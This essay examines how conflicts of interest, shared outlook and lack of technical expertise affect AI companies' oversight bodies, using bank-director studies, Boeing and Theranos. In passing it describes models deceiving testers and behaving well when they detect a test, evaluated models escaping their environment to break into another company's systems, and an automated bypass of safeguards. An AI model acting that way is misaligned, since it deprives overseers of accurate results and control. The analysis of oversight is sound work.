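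Ames has a direct conflict of interest, Boyd has a continuing loyalty to an employer, and Cole shares the military's outlook on which risks are serious. All three might give the committee the same arguments, so someone reading its minutes couldn't tell these influences apart. But the possible remedies differ. Ames could sell the shares or stay out of the vote, and Boyd could leave the institute. Cole has nothing to sell or resign from, and Cole's view of the risks might be correct.

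### Bankers who lend to the companies they direct

The best evidence on direct conflicts comes from finance, where a bank executive may sit on the board of a company that borrows from the bank. Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Financial Expertise of Directors*, traced the careers of directors at 282 large American non-financial companies from 1988 to 2001. Commercial bankers, whose banks make loans, sat on the board in 27% of the yearly observations. Investment bankers, whose banks arrange mergers and sell new shares and bonds, did so in 16%.

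Companies with a commercial banker on the board took out loans about $347 million larger than those of similar companies without one. Most of the extra money went to companies that could already borrow easily, rather than to promising companies that other lenders didn't understand, where a banker's help could be good for shareholders. At the companies that could borrow easily, loans involving the director's own bank were about $911 million larger, compared with $213 million at companies that had trouble raising money. The companies that could borrow easily and used a director's bank also had worse investment prospects than their industries, and lower returns on assets in the two years after the loan. Güner and colleagues concluded that the bankers were acting in the interests of creditors, who earn interest on a safe loan even if the borrower spends the money badly.

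Companies with an investment banker on the board paid about 11% less than average in fees when they sold bonds, perhaps because the director knew how to negotiate with other banks. The saving largely disappeared when the director's own bank handled the sale. Bankers also had little detectable effect on chief executives' pay, from which their banks had nothing to gain. An oversight body might therefore get good advice from a conflicted member on most subjects and bad advice on the few that affect the member's employer.

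The results for acquisitions are less clear. In the five days around an acquisition announcement, companies with an investment banker on the board lost an average of 1.33% relative to the market, while other companies lost 0.32%. The gap remained about one percentage point after Güner and colleagues accounted for other differences, but it was no longer statistically significant once they included more details of the deals. Even if the gap is real, it doesn't establish a motive. Tate told Knowledge at Wharton that the researchers couldn't tell whether the bankers were exploiting their seats or just giving poor advice.

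A later study of nearly 2,500 acquisitions from 1999 to 2008 found the opposite. Companies with investment bankers on their boards had announcement returns 0.8% higher, worth about $36 million to shareholders, according to Carrier Management (2014). Jiang, one of the researchers, attributed the contrast to their studying only bankers without a conflict of interest. The two studies cover different years and deals, but the comparison suggests that a bank's stake in a deal does more damage than a banker's way of thinking.

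Companies may also invite bankers onto their boards because they already plan to borrow. Güner and colleagues addressed this by measuring how much companies' investment depended on their own cash flow. At a typical company without a banker on the board, each extra dollar of cash flow was associated with 36 cents of extra investment. At a company with a commercial banker, it was associated with about 24 cents, since the company could borrow instead. The pattern persisted when the researchers excluded each banker's first two years on the board, the period in which a director recruited for a particular loan would have mattered most.

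The researchers also tested for cause and effect using a banking crisis in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which made bankers less attractive as directors. Companies that happened to fill many board seats between 1976 and 1985 ended up with fewer bankers, for reasons that had little to do with how much those companies needed to borrow in the 1990s. The pattern in investment still appeared, though with weaker statistical support, and a check using seats filled in the previous decade found no such pattern, as expected. The researchers had no similar test for investment bankers, so the findings on acquisitions and bond fees are weaker evidence of cause and effect.

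Kroszner and Strahan, in *Throwing Good Money After Bad?*, reached a more favorable conclusion about American bankers. They found that bankers mostly joined the boards of large companies with stable share prices and plenty of physical assets. Lenders and shareholders are less likely to disagree at such companies because loans are more likely to be repaid. When these companies borrowed from a director's bank, the terms looked similar to those of other loans. Kroszner and Strahan argued that bankers were avoiding boards where their duties to the bank and to the company's shareholders might conflict.

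If a bank has helped to run a borrower that goes bankrupt, a court may make the bank wait behind other creditors for its money. That risk is a weak deterrent at a company nobody expects to fail, which may be why Güner and colleagues still found signs of conflicts of interest at large, stable companies. AI companies could create a stronger deterrent, for example by refusing to do business with any firm whose executive sits on their oversight body. Some people with conflicts would then turn down the seat.

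### Directors who still work for an investor

An activist investor buys shares in a company to change how it is run, and often demands a seat on the board. The investor may fill the seat with one of its own employees, called a delegate director, or with someone it does not employ, called an independent nominee. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much a director's continuing loyalty to the investor matters.

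Connelly, DesJardine and colleagues (2025), in *Corporate social responsibility in the age of activist directorships*, studied companies that gained a director linked to an activist between 2008 and 2019. They matched each one with a similar company that had not. They then compared how often people reported that the companies were harming employees, customers, communities or others who don't own shares. The reports came from three sources:

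- **Ratings agencies**, which assess how companies treat workers, communities and the environment.
- **News media**, which tend to cover only the more serious violations.
- **Regulators**, such as the federal agencies for workplace safety and the environment.

Companies tended to become more valuable to their shareholders after an activist's director joined, but reports of harm to other people also rose. The increase was greatest when the director was a delegate, according to a summary by the Strategic Management Society.

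DesJardine doubts that the new directors usually object to protecting workers or the environment. "It's not, 90 percent of the time, ideological," he told the Stanford Social Innovation Review. More likely, a new director gets the board to focus on the share price, and the company cuts research and investment in equipment while spending more on share buybacks. This is similar to redirection, because a board can neglect workplace safety without anyone proposing to make the workplace less safe. A member of an AI oversight body could have the same effect by bringing up the supply of data centers at every meeting until the others had no time left to discuss test results.

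The study measures reports of harm, which may rise even if harm does not. An activist's campaign attracts journalists, who may discover violations that began years earlier. Using three sources reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because news coverage can also influence inspectors. Activists also tend to choose companies with disappointing finances, whose managers might have cut corners anyway. Matching can account only for differences the researchers could observe. The comparison between delegates and independent nominees has a similar weakness, because a fund may send its own employees to the companies where it wants the deepest cuts.

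A delegate can also carry information out of the boardroom. *Activist Directors and Agency Costs* found that about 70% of the slates of board candidates that hedge funds proposed included a fund employee. It also looked for leakage, meaning share price movements before news became public, using 635,450 notices of important events that 7,799 companies filed between 2000 and 2016. After an activist's candidate joined a board, leakage rose by 25 to 27 percentage points compared with similar companies. Price movements can't identify who leaked, but the timing points to the new directors or the people they talk to.

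Leaks from an AI oversight body could be more dangerous. Its members may learn how a model can break into computer networks, or that the company is considering a delay. A member employed by a supplier would have an obvious reason to mention the delay at work, and a member employed by a defense agency might feel a duty to report the model's hacking ability.

### When a member shares a constituency's outlook

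An outside group can influence people who receive nothing from it. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) he uses it to help explain why American regulators so often sided with banks before the financial crisis that began in 2007. He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people whom they see as members of their own group, who have higher status, or who belong to their social circle. He calls these influences identity, status and relationships. An official might feel all three when meeting a bank's lawyer if they went to the same law school, the lawyer earns several times as much, and their children are classmates.

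Experiments support parts of this account. In one that Kwak describes, trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random. In another, the researchers labeled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, and other players then offered the stars more money, even though the labels were effectively random too. These experiments involved small sums and short acquaintances, so they show that the influences exist but not that they can change a government's policy.

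Kwak's evidence about real regulators is mostly anecdotal. In 2010, staff setting up a new federal consumer protection agency visited a large financial company. One of the company's executives introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the new agency. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for a bank regulator. Kwak contrasts such regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, who often take the job to protect the environment and are therefore less inclined to identify with industrial companies.

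Status can also make people listen to someone on subjects outside that person's expertise. Kwak mentions a society in which people listened more to great turtle hunters than to others, although skill at hunting turtles is little evidence of skill in public affairs. Bernanke's Nobel Prize in economics might similarly lead the other trustees to defer to him on whether a model is deceiving its testers. His outlook would then shape the Trust's view of a subject he had never studied, even if he didn't intend it.

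Cultural capture is very hard to tell from honest judgment. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the agency that supervised national banks proposed a rule classifying late fees as interest. Under the rule, Citibank had to follow only the law of South Dakota, where it had based its credit card business. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the agency. The rule helped the banks, but Kwak accepts that someone could sincerely defend it, because complying with the rules of fifty states might make credit more expensive for everyone.

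Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, fully conceded that cultural capture is hard to prove. A regulatory decision usually has several possible causes, and nobody collects data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. He had argued in 2014 that the idea was still worth taking seriously, because rules that prevent only bribery and similar practices leave interest groups free to use every other kind of influence.

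The research on bankers gives some reason to think that outlook matters less than Kwak supposed. Güner and colleagues found that financial experts with no stake in a decision had little effect, although they presumably shared many of the bankers' beliefs. But the method could easily have missed the effect of a shared outlook, because it compared boards with different kinds of directors. If almost everyone on a large company's board thinks like a financier, adding one more will change very little. One person's outlook could make more difference on an AI oversight body with only four or five members from very different professions.

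### Ogunlesi, Fontaine, Nakasone and Bernanke

No outside group is known to have put any of these four people in their seats, so strictly speaking none of them is a delegate or an independent nominee. The distinction is useful here mainly for identifying members who still work for an organization with an interest in the company's decisions.

| Member | Position outside the AI company | Most plausible route for an outside interest |
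|---|---|---|
| Ogunlesi | Heads an investment firm with holdings in data centers and energy | Direct conflict of interest, and loyalty to the firm |
| Fontaine | Heads a defense and foreign policy think tank | Loyalty to the think tank and its supporters; shared outlook |
| Nakasone | Retired from the Army | Shared outlook; perhaps loyalty to former colleagues |
| Bernanke | Left the Federal Reserve in 2014 | Shared outlook |

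Ogunlesi is the most like a delegate. The usual remedy for a conflict like his is recusal, in which a director discloses the interest, leaves the discussion and doesn't vote. Recusal works well for a particular contract. If OpenAI wanted to rent a data center from a company that Ogunlesi's firm owned, the other directors could easily decide without him. Robin Vince could likewise stay out of a decision to borrow from BNY, the bank he runs.

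Recusal is much less useful for decisions about safety. Suppose OpenAI's directors were considering whether to stop training larger models for a year. That could reduce the value of data centers everywhere, even though the decision would involve no contract with Ogunlesi's firm. A recusal rule strict enough to cover such decisions would keep him out of many of the board's most important discussions, but a more lenient rule would let him vote on a question with large consequences for his employer. For someone with such broad interests, it may be better to give the seat to somebody else than to rely on recusal.

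Fontaine's outside interests depend on who funds the Center for a New American Security, the think tank he runs. If defense contractors provide much of its money, he has a practical reason not to offend them. If most of it comes from foundations worried about AI risk, he might feel pressure in the other direction. An outsider could therefore learn more about his independence from a list of the center's donors and the amounts they gave than from the fact that he owns no Anthropic shares.

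Matheny left the Trust to avoid conflicts with the policy work of RAND, which he ran. Fontaine's center also works on policy, yet he has stayed. There may be a good explanation, such as a difference in how closely the two organizations worked on rules for AI companies, but Matheny's departure makes it reasonable to ask for one.

Anthropic also lists Fontaine as a member of its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, alongside former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. He therefore advises the company on its government work while also helping, as a trustee, to choose the directors who supervise its managers. His place on the council could bring the trustees useful information about the government work, but it could also make him feel partly responsible for that work's success and reluctant to criticize it. In that case, in Kwak's terms, he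 would have begun to see the managers as members of his own group.

Nakasone and Bernanke no longer work for the institutions that made them well known. In a similar case, Güner and colleagues stopped counting retired bankers as bankers unless they had kept a seat on their bank's board. They assumed that retirement would remove the conflict of interest, but didn't test whether retired bankers behaved differently from serving ones. Retirement from public office also leaves people free to advise banks or defense contractors for pay, so a former official's current clients matter more than the date of retirement.

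Even without such clients, a member who has retired after decades in one field is likely to keep the outlook formed there. A general who has spent years defending networks against foreign governments will probably notice the risk of spies stealing a model sooner than the risk of the model deceiving its users. A central banker may think first of panics and unemployment. People are often appointed for such an outlook, and it does no harm as long as other members notice different dangers and have equal influence.

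### The case against Nakasone and Fontaine

Snowden made the harshest public criticism of Nakasone's appointment in June 2024. He argued that there was only one reason to put a former NSA director on OpenAI's board and called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth," as Roytburg reported. Snowden had exposed the NSA's mass surveillance, and OpenAI holds the private conversations of a great many people. He probably meant that Nakasone would remain loyal to the agency and help it get access to those conversations.

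Snowden offered no evidence that Nakasone had done or planned any such thing. The claim that there could be only one reason to appoint him is wrong, because someone who has run both the NSA and US Cyber Command is clearly qualified to protect a model's weights from foreign spies. A more modest criticism is harder to dismiss. Intelligence agencies and the public can have opposing interests in how much data a company keeps and when it gives data to the government, and Nakasone spent his career on the agencies' side. He could sincerely consider a government request for users' data reasonable when a civil liberties lawyer would fight it.

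Recusal could help only if the committee recognized a request from the NSA as a conflict of interest. The usual rules look for a financial interest or a current employer, so they might not apply to Nakasone, who has retired from the agency. OpenAI could adopt a broader rule that kept former officials out of decisions about their old agencies. That rule would cover requests from the NSA, but it would not affect how Nakasone weighed the danger of espionage against the danger of surveillance in other decisions.

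The case against Fontaine's appointment begins with its timing. *Anthropic appoints a national security expert to its governing trust* (Wiggers, 2025) reported that the appointment came a day after Anthropic announced new models for US national security customers. The trustees had probably been considering him for much longer, so the announcement is unlikely to have caused the appointment. But both could have come from a plan to do more business with the government, because the trustees consult Anthropic about new members and its managers can tell them what would help the company.

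Anthropic can reply that Fontaine, like all its trustees, has no financial stake in the company. This removes one temptation to approve a risky model, but it doesn't address a trustee's ties to another employer. In the vote on the software model, Boyd, Cole and Ames could all have met Anthropic's requirement, even though Ames held shares in a contractor. To exclude Ames, a rule would also have to cover investments in suppliers, customers and competitors.

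A better reply, which Anthropic hinted at when it announced the appointment, is that national security and AI safety overlap. Terrorists could use a model to make a biological weapon, criminals could use one to shut down a power grid, and a foreign government could steal one and remove its safeguards. Someone who has worked on such threats may take catastrophic risks more seriously than most businesspeople would. On these threats, Fontaine's background could make the trustees more cautious.

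The overlap is smaller when the danger comes from the model itself, since keeping it out of foreign hands doesn't help its developers control it. Someone mainly worried about losing control of a powerful model has a reason to delay it until testing is finished, while someone mainly worried about China may see that delay as the greater risk. Both would say they were trying to prevent a catastrophe. Fontaine said on his appointment that companies must consider the consequences of AI for "our security, our jobs, and our human interactions," a list broad enough to fit either view. His priority might become clear if Anthropic's testers found signs of deception in a model that the Defense Department was waiting for.

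## Whether prominent outsiders displace technical safety expertise

If Anthropic's testers found signs of deception in a model, Fontaine and the other trustees would probably learn about it from a company report. Suppose the company reported that the model lied to its testers in only 3 of 1,000 trials. Any trustee could ask the managers whether they were worried, but a specialist in alignment would ask whether the model could recognize a test. If it could, the low figure might mean only that the model behaves well when it detects that it is being watched. A trustee who doesn't know this can happen has no reason to ask, and managers who want to release the model have little reason to bring it up.

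Critics of prominent appointments fear that they leave no room for technical safety specialists. An oversight body has few seats, so when one goes to someone with standing or access, a specialist can't have it. A body without specialists must accept the managers' account of technical matters, even though it exists to check what the managers do.

How much technical expertise an oversight body loses depends on who else is on it. If a banker replaces one of three alignment researchers on a five-member body, the other two can still challenge a test result, but if the banker replaces the only researcher, nobody can. The number of seats matters too. The OpenAI Foundation's board grew in 2026, so a banker could join without a researcher leaving. Anthropic's Trust can't grow beyond five members, which makes displacement more plausible. But one seat was still empty in November, so Bernanke, Fontaine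 and Stubbs were not keeping a specialist out.

### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a false reading from a single sensor caused new flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing's stockholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) describes what the board did and did not do. The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it had to assume the stockholders' allegations were true, but many of them came from minutes, emails and reports that Boeing had handed over.

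Several directors were known for their careers in government. Kenneth Duberstein had been Ronald Reagan's chief of staff, Edmund Giambastiani was a retired admiral, Susan Schwab had been the US trade representative and Caroline Kennedy had been ambassador to Japan. Others had run insurance, drug or energy companies. But the board also included people who knew aviation. Dennis Muilenburg, the chairman and chief executive, was an aerospace engineer, Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines, and David Calhoun had run General Electric's aircraft engine business.

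No committee of Boeing's board was responsible for overseeing airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but its regular reviews did not cover whether the planes were safe. The board did not schedule discussions of airplane safety or require managers to report on it. Engineers had procedures for reviewing safety problems, but their reports went to managers and did not reach the board. Muilenburg sent the directors a monthly summary that dealt mainly with business performance.

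The first crash changed little. The directors held their first call about it more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. Muilenburg assured them that the plane was safe. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, they decided to delay an internal investigation until regulators had finished theirs.

The board then set up a temporary committee to examine how Boeing designed its planes, and in August 2019 it created a permanent committee on aerospace safety. It also made safety experience a criterion for choosing new directors. Boeing set up a company-wide safety organization and had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to business unit heads.

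Under Delaware law, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor a company's most important risks or if they ignore clear warnings. The court found that Boeing's stockholders had made an adequate case on both grounds. Boeing had pointed to its constant dealings with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the court did not accept these as proof that the directors themselves were monitoring safety. The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

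In the court's account, nobody at Boeing was required to tell its directors about the danger of relying on one sensor, though Calhoun or Kellner could probably have understood it. A director who specialized in safety might have noticed that no safety reports were arriving and asked why. This is a narrower lesson than the one often drawn from Boeing, about what goes wrong when politicians and financiers run a company of engineers. But Boeing's later record is a reason not to expect too much from new committees and directors. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place.

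### What the Theranos directors did not ask

The directors of Theranos, a startup that claimed to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood, had less relevant knowledge than Boeing's. Former Secretary of State George Shultz joined the board in 2011, the same month he met with the founder, Elizabeth Holmes. Fortune (2014) reported that he had introduced nearly all the other outside directors to the company. They included Henry Kissinger, former Defense Secretary William Perry, former senators Sam Nunn and Bill Frist, Admiral Gary Roughead and General James Mattis.

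*Theranos' board* (Reingold, 2015) argued that the company had chosen these people for their connections to government and regulators. By Reingold's count, six of the twelve directors were retired officials with no medical or technology experience, and their average age was 80. That count is a little harsh on Perry, who had founded an electronics company before entering government. The board also had two members with medical training: Frist, a former heart surgeon, and William Foege, a retired epidemiologist who had led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Theranos cited both in its defense, along with a separate medical advisory board. But a surgeon can use blood tests without needing to know how to build or validate a machine that performs them.

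In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines. According to MedCity News' *Theranos board*, a senior employee had said that Theranos's own device handled only 15 of the 240 tests the company offered. A specialist in laboratory testing could have found this out by asking which machine ran each test and how the results compared with those of an ordinary laboratory.

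When asked in later testimony about Theranos's use of other companies' machines, Shultz replied, "I didn't probe into it. It didn't occur to me." Bloomberg (2017) reported that Roughead knew Theranos sometimes used such machines but learned how often only from the press. Even then, he did not ask Holmes directly whether the technology worked. He testified that he lacked "the information that would tell me that it's true or not true."

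Unlike most directors, Shultz had a relative inside the company. His grandson Tyler worked at Theranos and told him that the technology had serious problems, but Shultz believed Holmes. He couldn't judge the warning himself, so he relied on his opinion of the two people who disagreed. Boeing's board, by contrast, had members who could have judged a technical warning but did not receive one.

Theranos voided or corrected close to a million test results, closed its laboratories and accepted a two-year ban on running any. Shultz, Kissinger and Roughead left the board, while Mattis was still a director in late 2016, when Donald Trump chose him as Secretary of Defense, according to Fortune (2016). The company shut down in 2018, and juries convicted Holmes and the company's former president, Sunny Balwani, of fraud in 2022.

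### What two famous failures can prove

The Boeing and Theranos cases are well known because they went badly, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose 10 of 200 companies with boards full of retired statesmen have a serious safety failure, and so do 10 of 200 companies with specialists on their boards. The statesmen have then made no difference, but anyone could still pick two failures from the first group and tell a convincing story blaming the statesmen.

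The cases show that distinguished directors are not a sufficient safeguard. They also show how a board can remain ignorant of something its employees know. But they can't establish how often this happens, or that a specialist would have prevented it.

Both failures had other causes. A former laboratory worker testified that Theranos employees hid things from regulators and from visitors who came for demonstrations, so a staged test might have satisfied even a specialist. Holmes also controlled most of the shareholder votes and could have removed a director who asked too many questions. The FAA had plenty of aerospace engineers and still approved Boeing's plane, partly because it had delegated much of the work to Boeing and, with incomplete information, did not fully understand how the software had changed.

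### Environmental experts on boards

Comparing many companies, including those where nothing dramatic happened, is a better way to learn whether specialists matter. *From attention to action* (Asad, Hennig and colleagues, 2023) does this for environmental experts. It covers 1,517 listed non-financial companies in the United States, Canada and 13 European countries from 2003 to 2016.

Each director received one point for each of four kinds of environmental experience: an award, work with an outside organization such as a charity, a past job, and a seat on a board's environmental committee. These were identified by searching directors' biographies for words such as "ecology" and removing false matches such as "gynecology." A board's expertise was the sum of its directors' points. The average was only 0.79, so most boards had little or none.

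Asad and colleagues compared this total with two measures from a commercial database. The first, scored from 0 to 100, was a company's environmental performance the following year, which combined cutting emissions, saving resources and developing cleaner products. The second, scored from 0 to 1, was how much attention the company gave to employees, customers, suppliers, local communities and shareholders. They adjusted for the company's size, profits, industry and other characteristics.

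| Outcome | Average | Change with each point of expertise | Statistical significance |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Environmental performance (0 to 100) | 32.47 | +0.504 | Only at the 10% level |
| Attention to the five groups (0 to 1) | 0.32 | +0.006 | At the 5% level |

These effects are small. A director with all four kinds of experience would be associated with an environmental score about two points higher. Given the standard error, the true change per point could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to about one. The evidence for greater attention is stronger, but that measure relies on questions such as whether a company has a policy of treating suppliers as key partners, and adopting a policy is easier than cutting emissions.

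The researchers' measure of expertise may also exaggerate its effect. A director with no environmental background earns a point by joining the board's environmental committee, and a company that has such a committee probably cares about the environment already. Companies that plan to reduce pollution may also look for directors who can help. Measuring performance a year later doesn't solve this, because both boards and environmental records change slowly.

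Two other results bear on AI companies. Companies with a larger share of outsiders on their boards tended to have slightly worse environmental scores, after accounting for expertise. This was not the subject of the study and could have many causes, but it doesn't support the hope that independence can substitute for knowledge. The link between expertise and performance was also stronger in countries where Green parties held more seats in parliament, the study's measure of pressure from environmental law. Experts may have more influence over managers when the law supports their advice. Few laws set detailed safety requirements for advanced AI, so a specialist at an AI company would have less of this support.

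The study can't show how much an alignment researcher would contribute to an oversight body. One expert among eight or more company directors has less influence than one among five trustees. More importantly, a specialist's main value might be stopping one disastrous release in ten years, and a study of average yearly scores is badly suited to detecting that.

### The case for a generalist Trust

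Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's Trust looks like a good governance body and not a safety body, a concern about the future as much as the present. He concluded from the share prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trustees for now, but that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left. If so, the trustees' lack of technical knowledge will matter more once the Trust runs the company. Mowshowitz also thought the prospectus played down the danger from AI and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Trustees who relied on similar documents might not realize that anything was missing.

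The directors whom the trustees oversee can't easily fill the gap. In October, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Neither is an AI specialist. Narasimhan is a physician who ran drug development at Novartis before leading the company, and his knowledge of how a regulated industry tests products that can kill people may be quite useful. But the director who knows the most about AI is almost certainly Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Boeing's board was in a similar position when it relied on Muilenburg, its chief executive.

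There is still a good case for generalists. The trustees' main task is to choose and remove directors, which requires judgment about people more than knowledge of machine learning. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that selecting five people for such decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals," and technical skill doesn't guarantee character. The dangers are also too varied for five people to be experts in all of them, and the knowledge of a researcher who has left a laboratory to avoid conflicts of interest may soon be out of date.

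On this view, staff and outside evaluators should supply the technical knowledge, and the trustees should decide what to do with it. Anthropic has given trustees its reports on a model's safeguards and dangerous abilities before releasing the model. It has also agreed to let evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, work inside the company with access much like an employee's.

Similarly, judges regularly decide technical disputes without being engineers or doctors, but they usually hear from experts on both sides, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Trustees who heard only from Anthropic's staff would get one side. Having an advisory board would not necessarily fix this, since directors may learn nothing from it, as at Theranos. For a generalist Trust to work well, outside evaluators would need to report to it directly, before managers summarized their findings.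 The trustees would also need to know when to ask for a second opinion, which is difficult without some technical knowledge.

Stubbs may help with this. Kahn reported that Stubbs was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024 and the first project scientist for a large observatory in Chile. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised him for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field." Someone who has spent decades looking for errors in measurements would probably want to know how testers arrived at 3 deceptions in 1,000 trials. He might not know that models can detect when they are being tested, but he could understand the problem quickly if an evaluator explained it. Appointing an alignment researcher to the vacant seat would still improve the Trust without losing any of its generalists.

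### Kolter and Christiano at OpenAI

OpenAI has put specialists on its oversight body. When Zico Kolter joined in August 2024, OpenAI (2024) emphasized his research on making machine learning systems robust, meaning hard to trick into errors. In 2023 his team had found an automated way to bypass language models' safeguards. A committee chair with that background is unlikely to assume a model is safe just because it refuses harmful requests in ordinary use.

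Paul Christiano joined him in September 2026. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The OpenAI Foundation announced a more limited role for Christiano than some reports described. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* incorrectly reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company.

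| | Foundation's board | Safety and Security Committee | Company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kolter** | Director | Chair | No seat, but may attend as an observer |
| **Christiano** | Director | Member | Non-voting observer |

Both can therefore vote on the Foundation's decisions and the committee's, but not on the company's business. As observers, they can hear the company's directors discuss a model before managers present it to the committee. This reduces their reliance on managers' reports, the kind of reliance that hurt Boeing's board. Their training should also help them judge what they hear. OpenAI did not have to remove Nakasone to gain either advantage, so appointing a general two months before Kolter joined did not displace technical expertise there.

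Specialists also have conflicts of interest and loyalties. When Kolter joined, he was also an adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup whose customers could include AI companies. Christiano might find it hard to conclude that a training method he helped create is inadequate, or might identify with former colleagues at OpenAI, as Kwak's account of regulators would predict. His public criticism of AI companies when he joined is some evidence against this worry. Like a board of bankers, a committee made up entirely of alignment researchers could also share blind spots.

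People with these skills are also scarce outside the companies. When Christiano joined OpenAI's committee, he kept his post as a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he agreed to stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The government therefore lost the use of an experienced evaluator for that work.

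## When a seat carries enough power to matter

Kolter and Christiano may recognize a misleading safety test, but they also need enough votes, information and legal authority to stop a release or make OpenAI's managers fix the problem. Research on companies that gave board seats to workers, suppliers or local residents suggests that a new board member can easily end up with little control over what the company does.

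### Stakeholders and workers on company boards

A company's stakeholders are the people its decisions affect, such as employees, customers, suppliers and neighbors. Luoma and Goodstein (1999), in *Stakeholders and corporate boards*, used data on 224 companies from 1984 to 1994 to study what leads companies to give stakeholders board seats. The legal environment, industry regulation and company size all helped predict whether stakeholders sat on the board, but none predicted whether they sat on its key committees. Boards leave much of their detailed work to committees, so a company could respond to legal pressure by adding a stakeholder to the board while the same people kept preparing the important decisions.

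The legal environment and company size also helped predict whether a board set up a separate committee for stakeholders' concerns. Such a committee could give stakeholders more influence or keep their concerns away from the main business. Luoma and Goodstein counted seats and committees but did not measure what their members achieved, so their results fit either possibility. The same doubt applies to any AI company's safety committee until we know what it can make managers do.

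Germany provides a stronger test of what seats achieve. A German law reserved a third of the seats on stock corporations' supervisory boards for workers' representatives. In August 1994, the country dropped this rule for newly incorporated companies with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for most existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares companies incorporated before and after that date. Because the date of incorporation determined which rule applied, companies that already treated workers well could not distort the result by choosing to have worker directors.

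The worker directors did not raise wages or workers' share of profits, but companies that had them invested more in buildings and equipment and outsourced less. Jäger and colleagues suggested that workers might have bargained over investment, or that regular contact in the boardroom improved relations between the two sides.

Worker directors with a third of the seats can't outvote the shareholders' representatives. The German results suggest that a minority can still influence decisions that may benefit both sides, but has trouble making the majority give up money. Some safety measures resemble the investment decisions. For example, managers may welcome advice on preventing a model from deleting customers' files, because customers will pay more for a reliable product. A six-month delay is more like a wage increase, since the company pays for it and other people get much of the benefit.

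### What one vote is worth

Suppose a new member of an oversight body wants to delay a model. Under majority rule, that member's vote decides the outcome only if the others split evenly. The table gives the chance of an even split, assuming the others decide independently. The body sizes in the table match those of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, if its 2024 members have all stayed, and the OpenAI Foundation's board.

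| Chance that each other member supports the delay | Committee of five | Board of eleven |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.15% |

In the bottom row, the newcomer's vote matters only if two of the other four committee members support the delay and two oppose it. Each of the six possible pairs of supporters has a probability of 0.1² × 0.9², or 0.81%, for a total of about 5%. On the board of eleven, the newcomer's vote would matter only about once in 670 decisions. When most members tend to side with managers, a seat on a small committee therefore carries much more power than a seat on a large board.

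Persuading colleagues matters even more. If the newcomer votes for a delay and each of the other four committee members has a 10% chance of agreeing, the delay passes about 5% of the time. If the newcomer's evidence raises that chance to 50%, the delay passes 69% of the time. These figures are only illustrative because real members influence one another, but they show why a member's access to information can matter more than the vote.

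A member with another job can't read thousands of test results, and managers' summaries may leave out the most worrying ones. Even two or three staff working for the oversight body could read the full results and check the summaries for omissions. The body also needs a right to act when managers disagree with it. If managers need its approval, a model stays unreleased until the members approve it, but if the members can only halt a release, the model goes out unless they learn of the problem in time.

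### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI originally proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Under the memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General in October 2025, the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, keeps its power over the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell most of its business or issue new shares with the right to vote on directors.

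These powers depend on special shares, which the Foundation's board may decide to give up. The Foundation must notify California at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control or an amendment that significantly weakens the shares. That gives the attorney general time to object but not a veto.

The Safety and Security Committee can intervene in a release much faster than the Foundation could by replacing directors. Even after Altman or his delegate has approved a model, the committee can demand more safeguards or halt the release. The memorandum also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Kolter has testified about a "final review" of models, so the committee apparently examines at least some of them before release.

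OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the approval right. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy advocates who opposed the reorganization, complained that outsiders therefore can't tell which decisions the right covers. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to adopt a cheaper training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. They might see this as an engineering choice, while Kolter might see it as a safety decision. Whether they need his committee's consent could then depend on the contract's wording.

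The committee's authority before release matters because a model can do harm while its developers are still testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. A power that applied only to releases would not have covered that incident. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of safety practices in both development and deployment, but a right to oversee testing doesn't guarantee that anyone will tell the committee about a problem.

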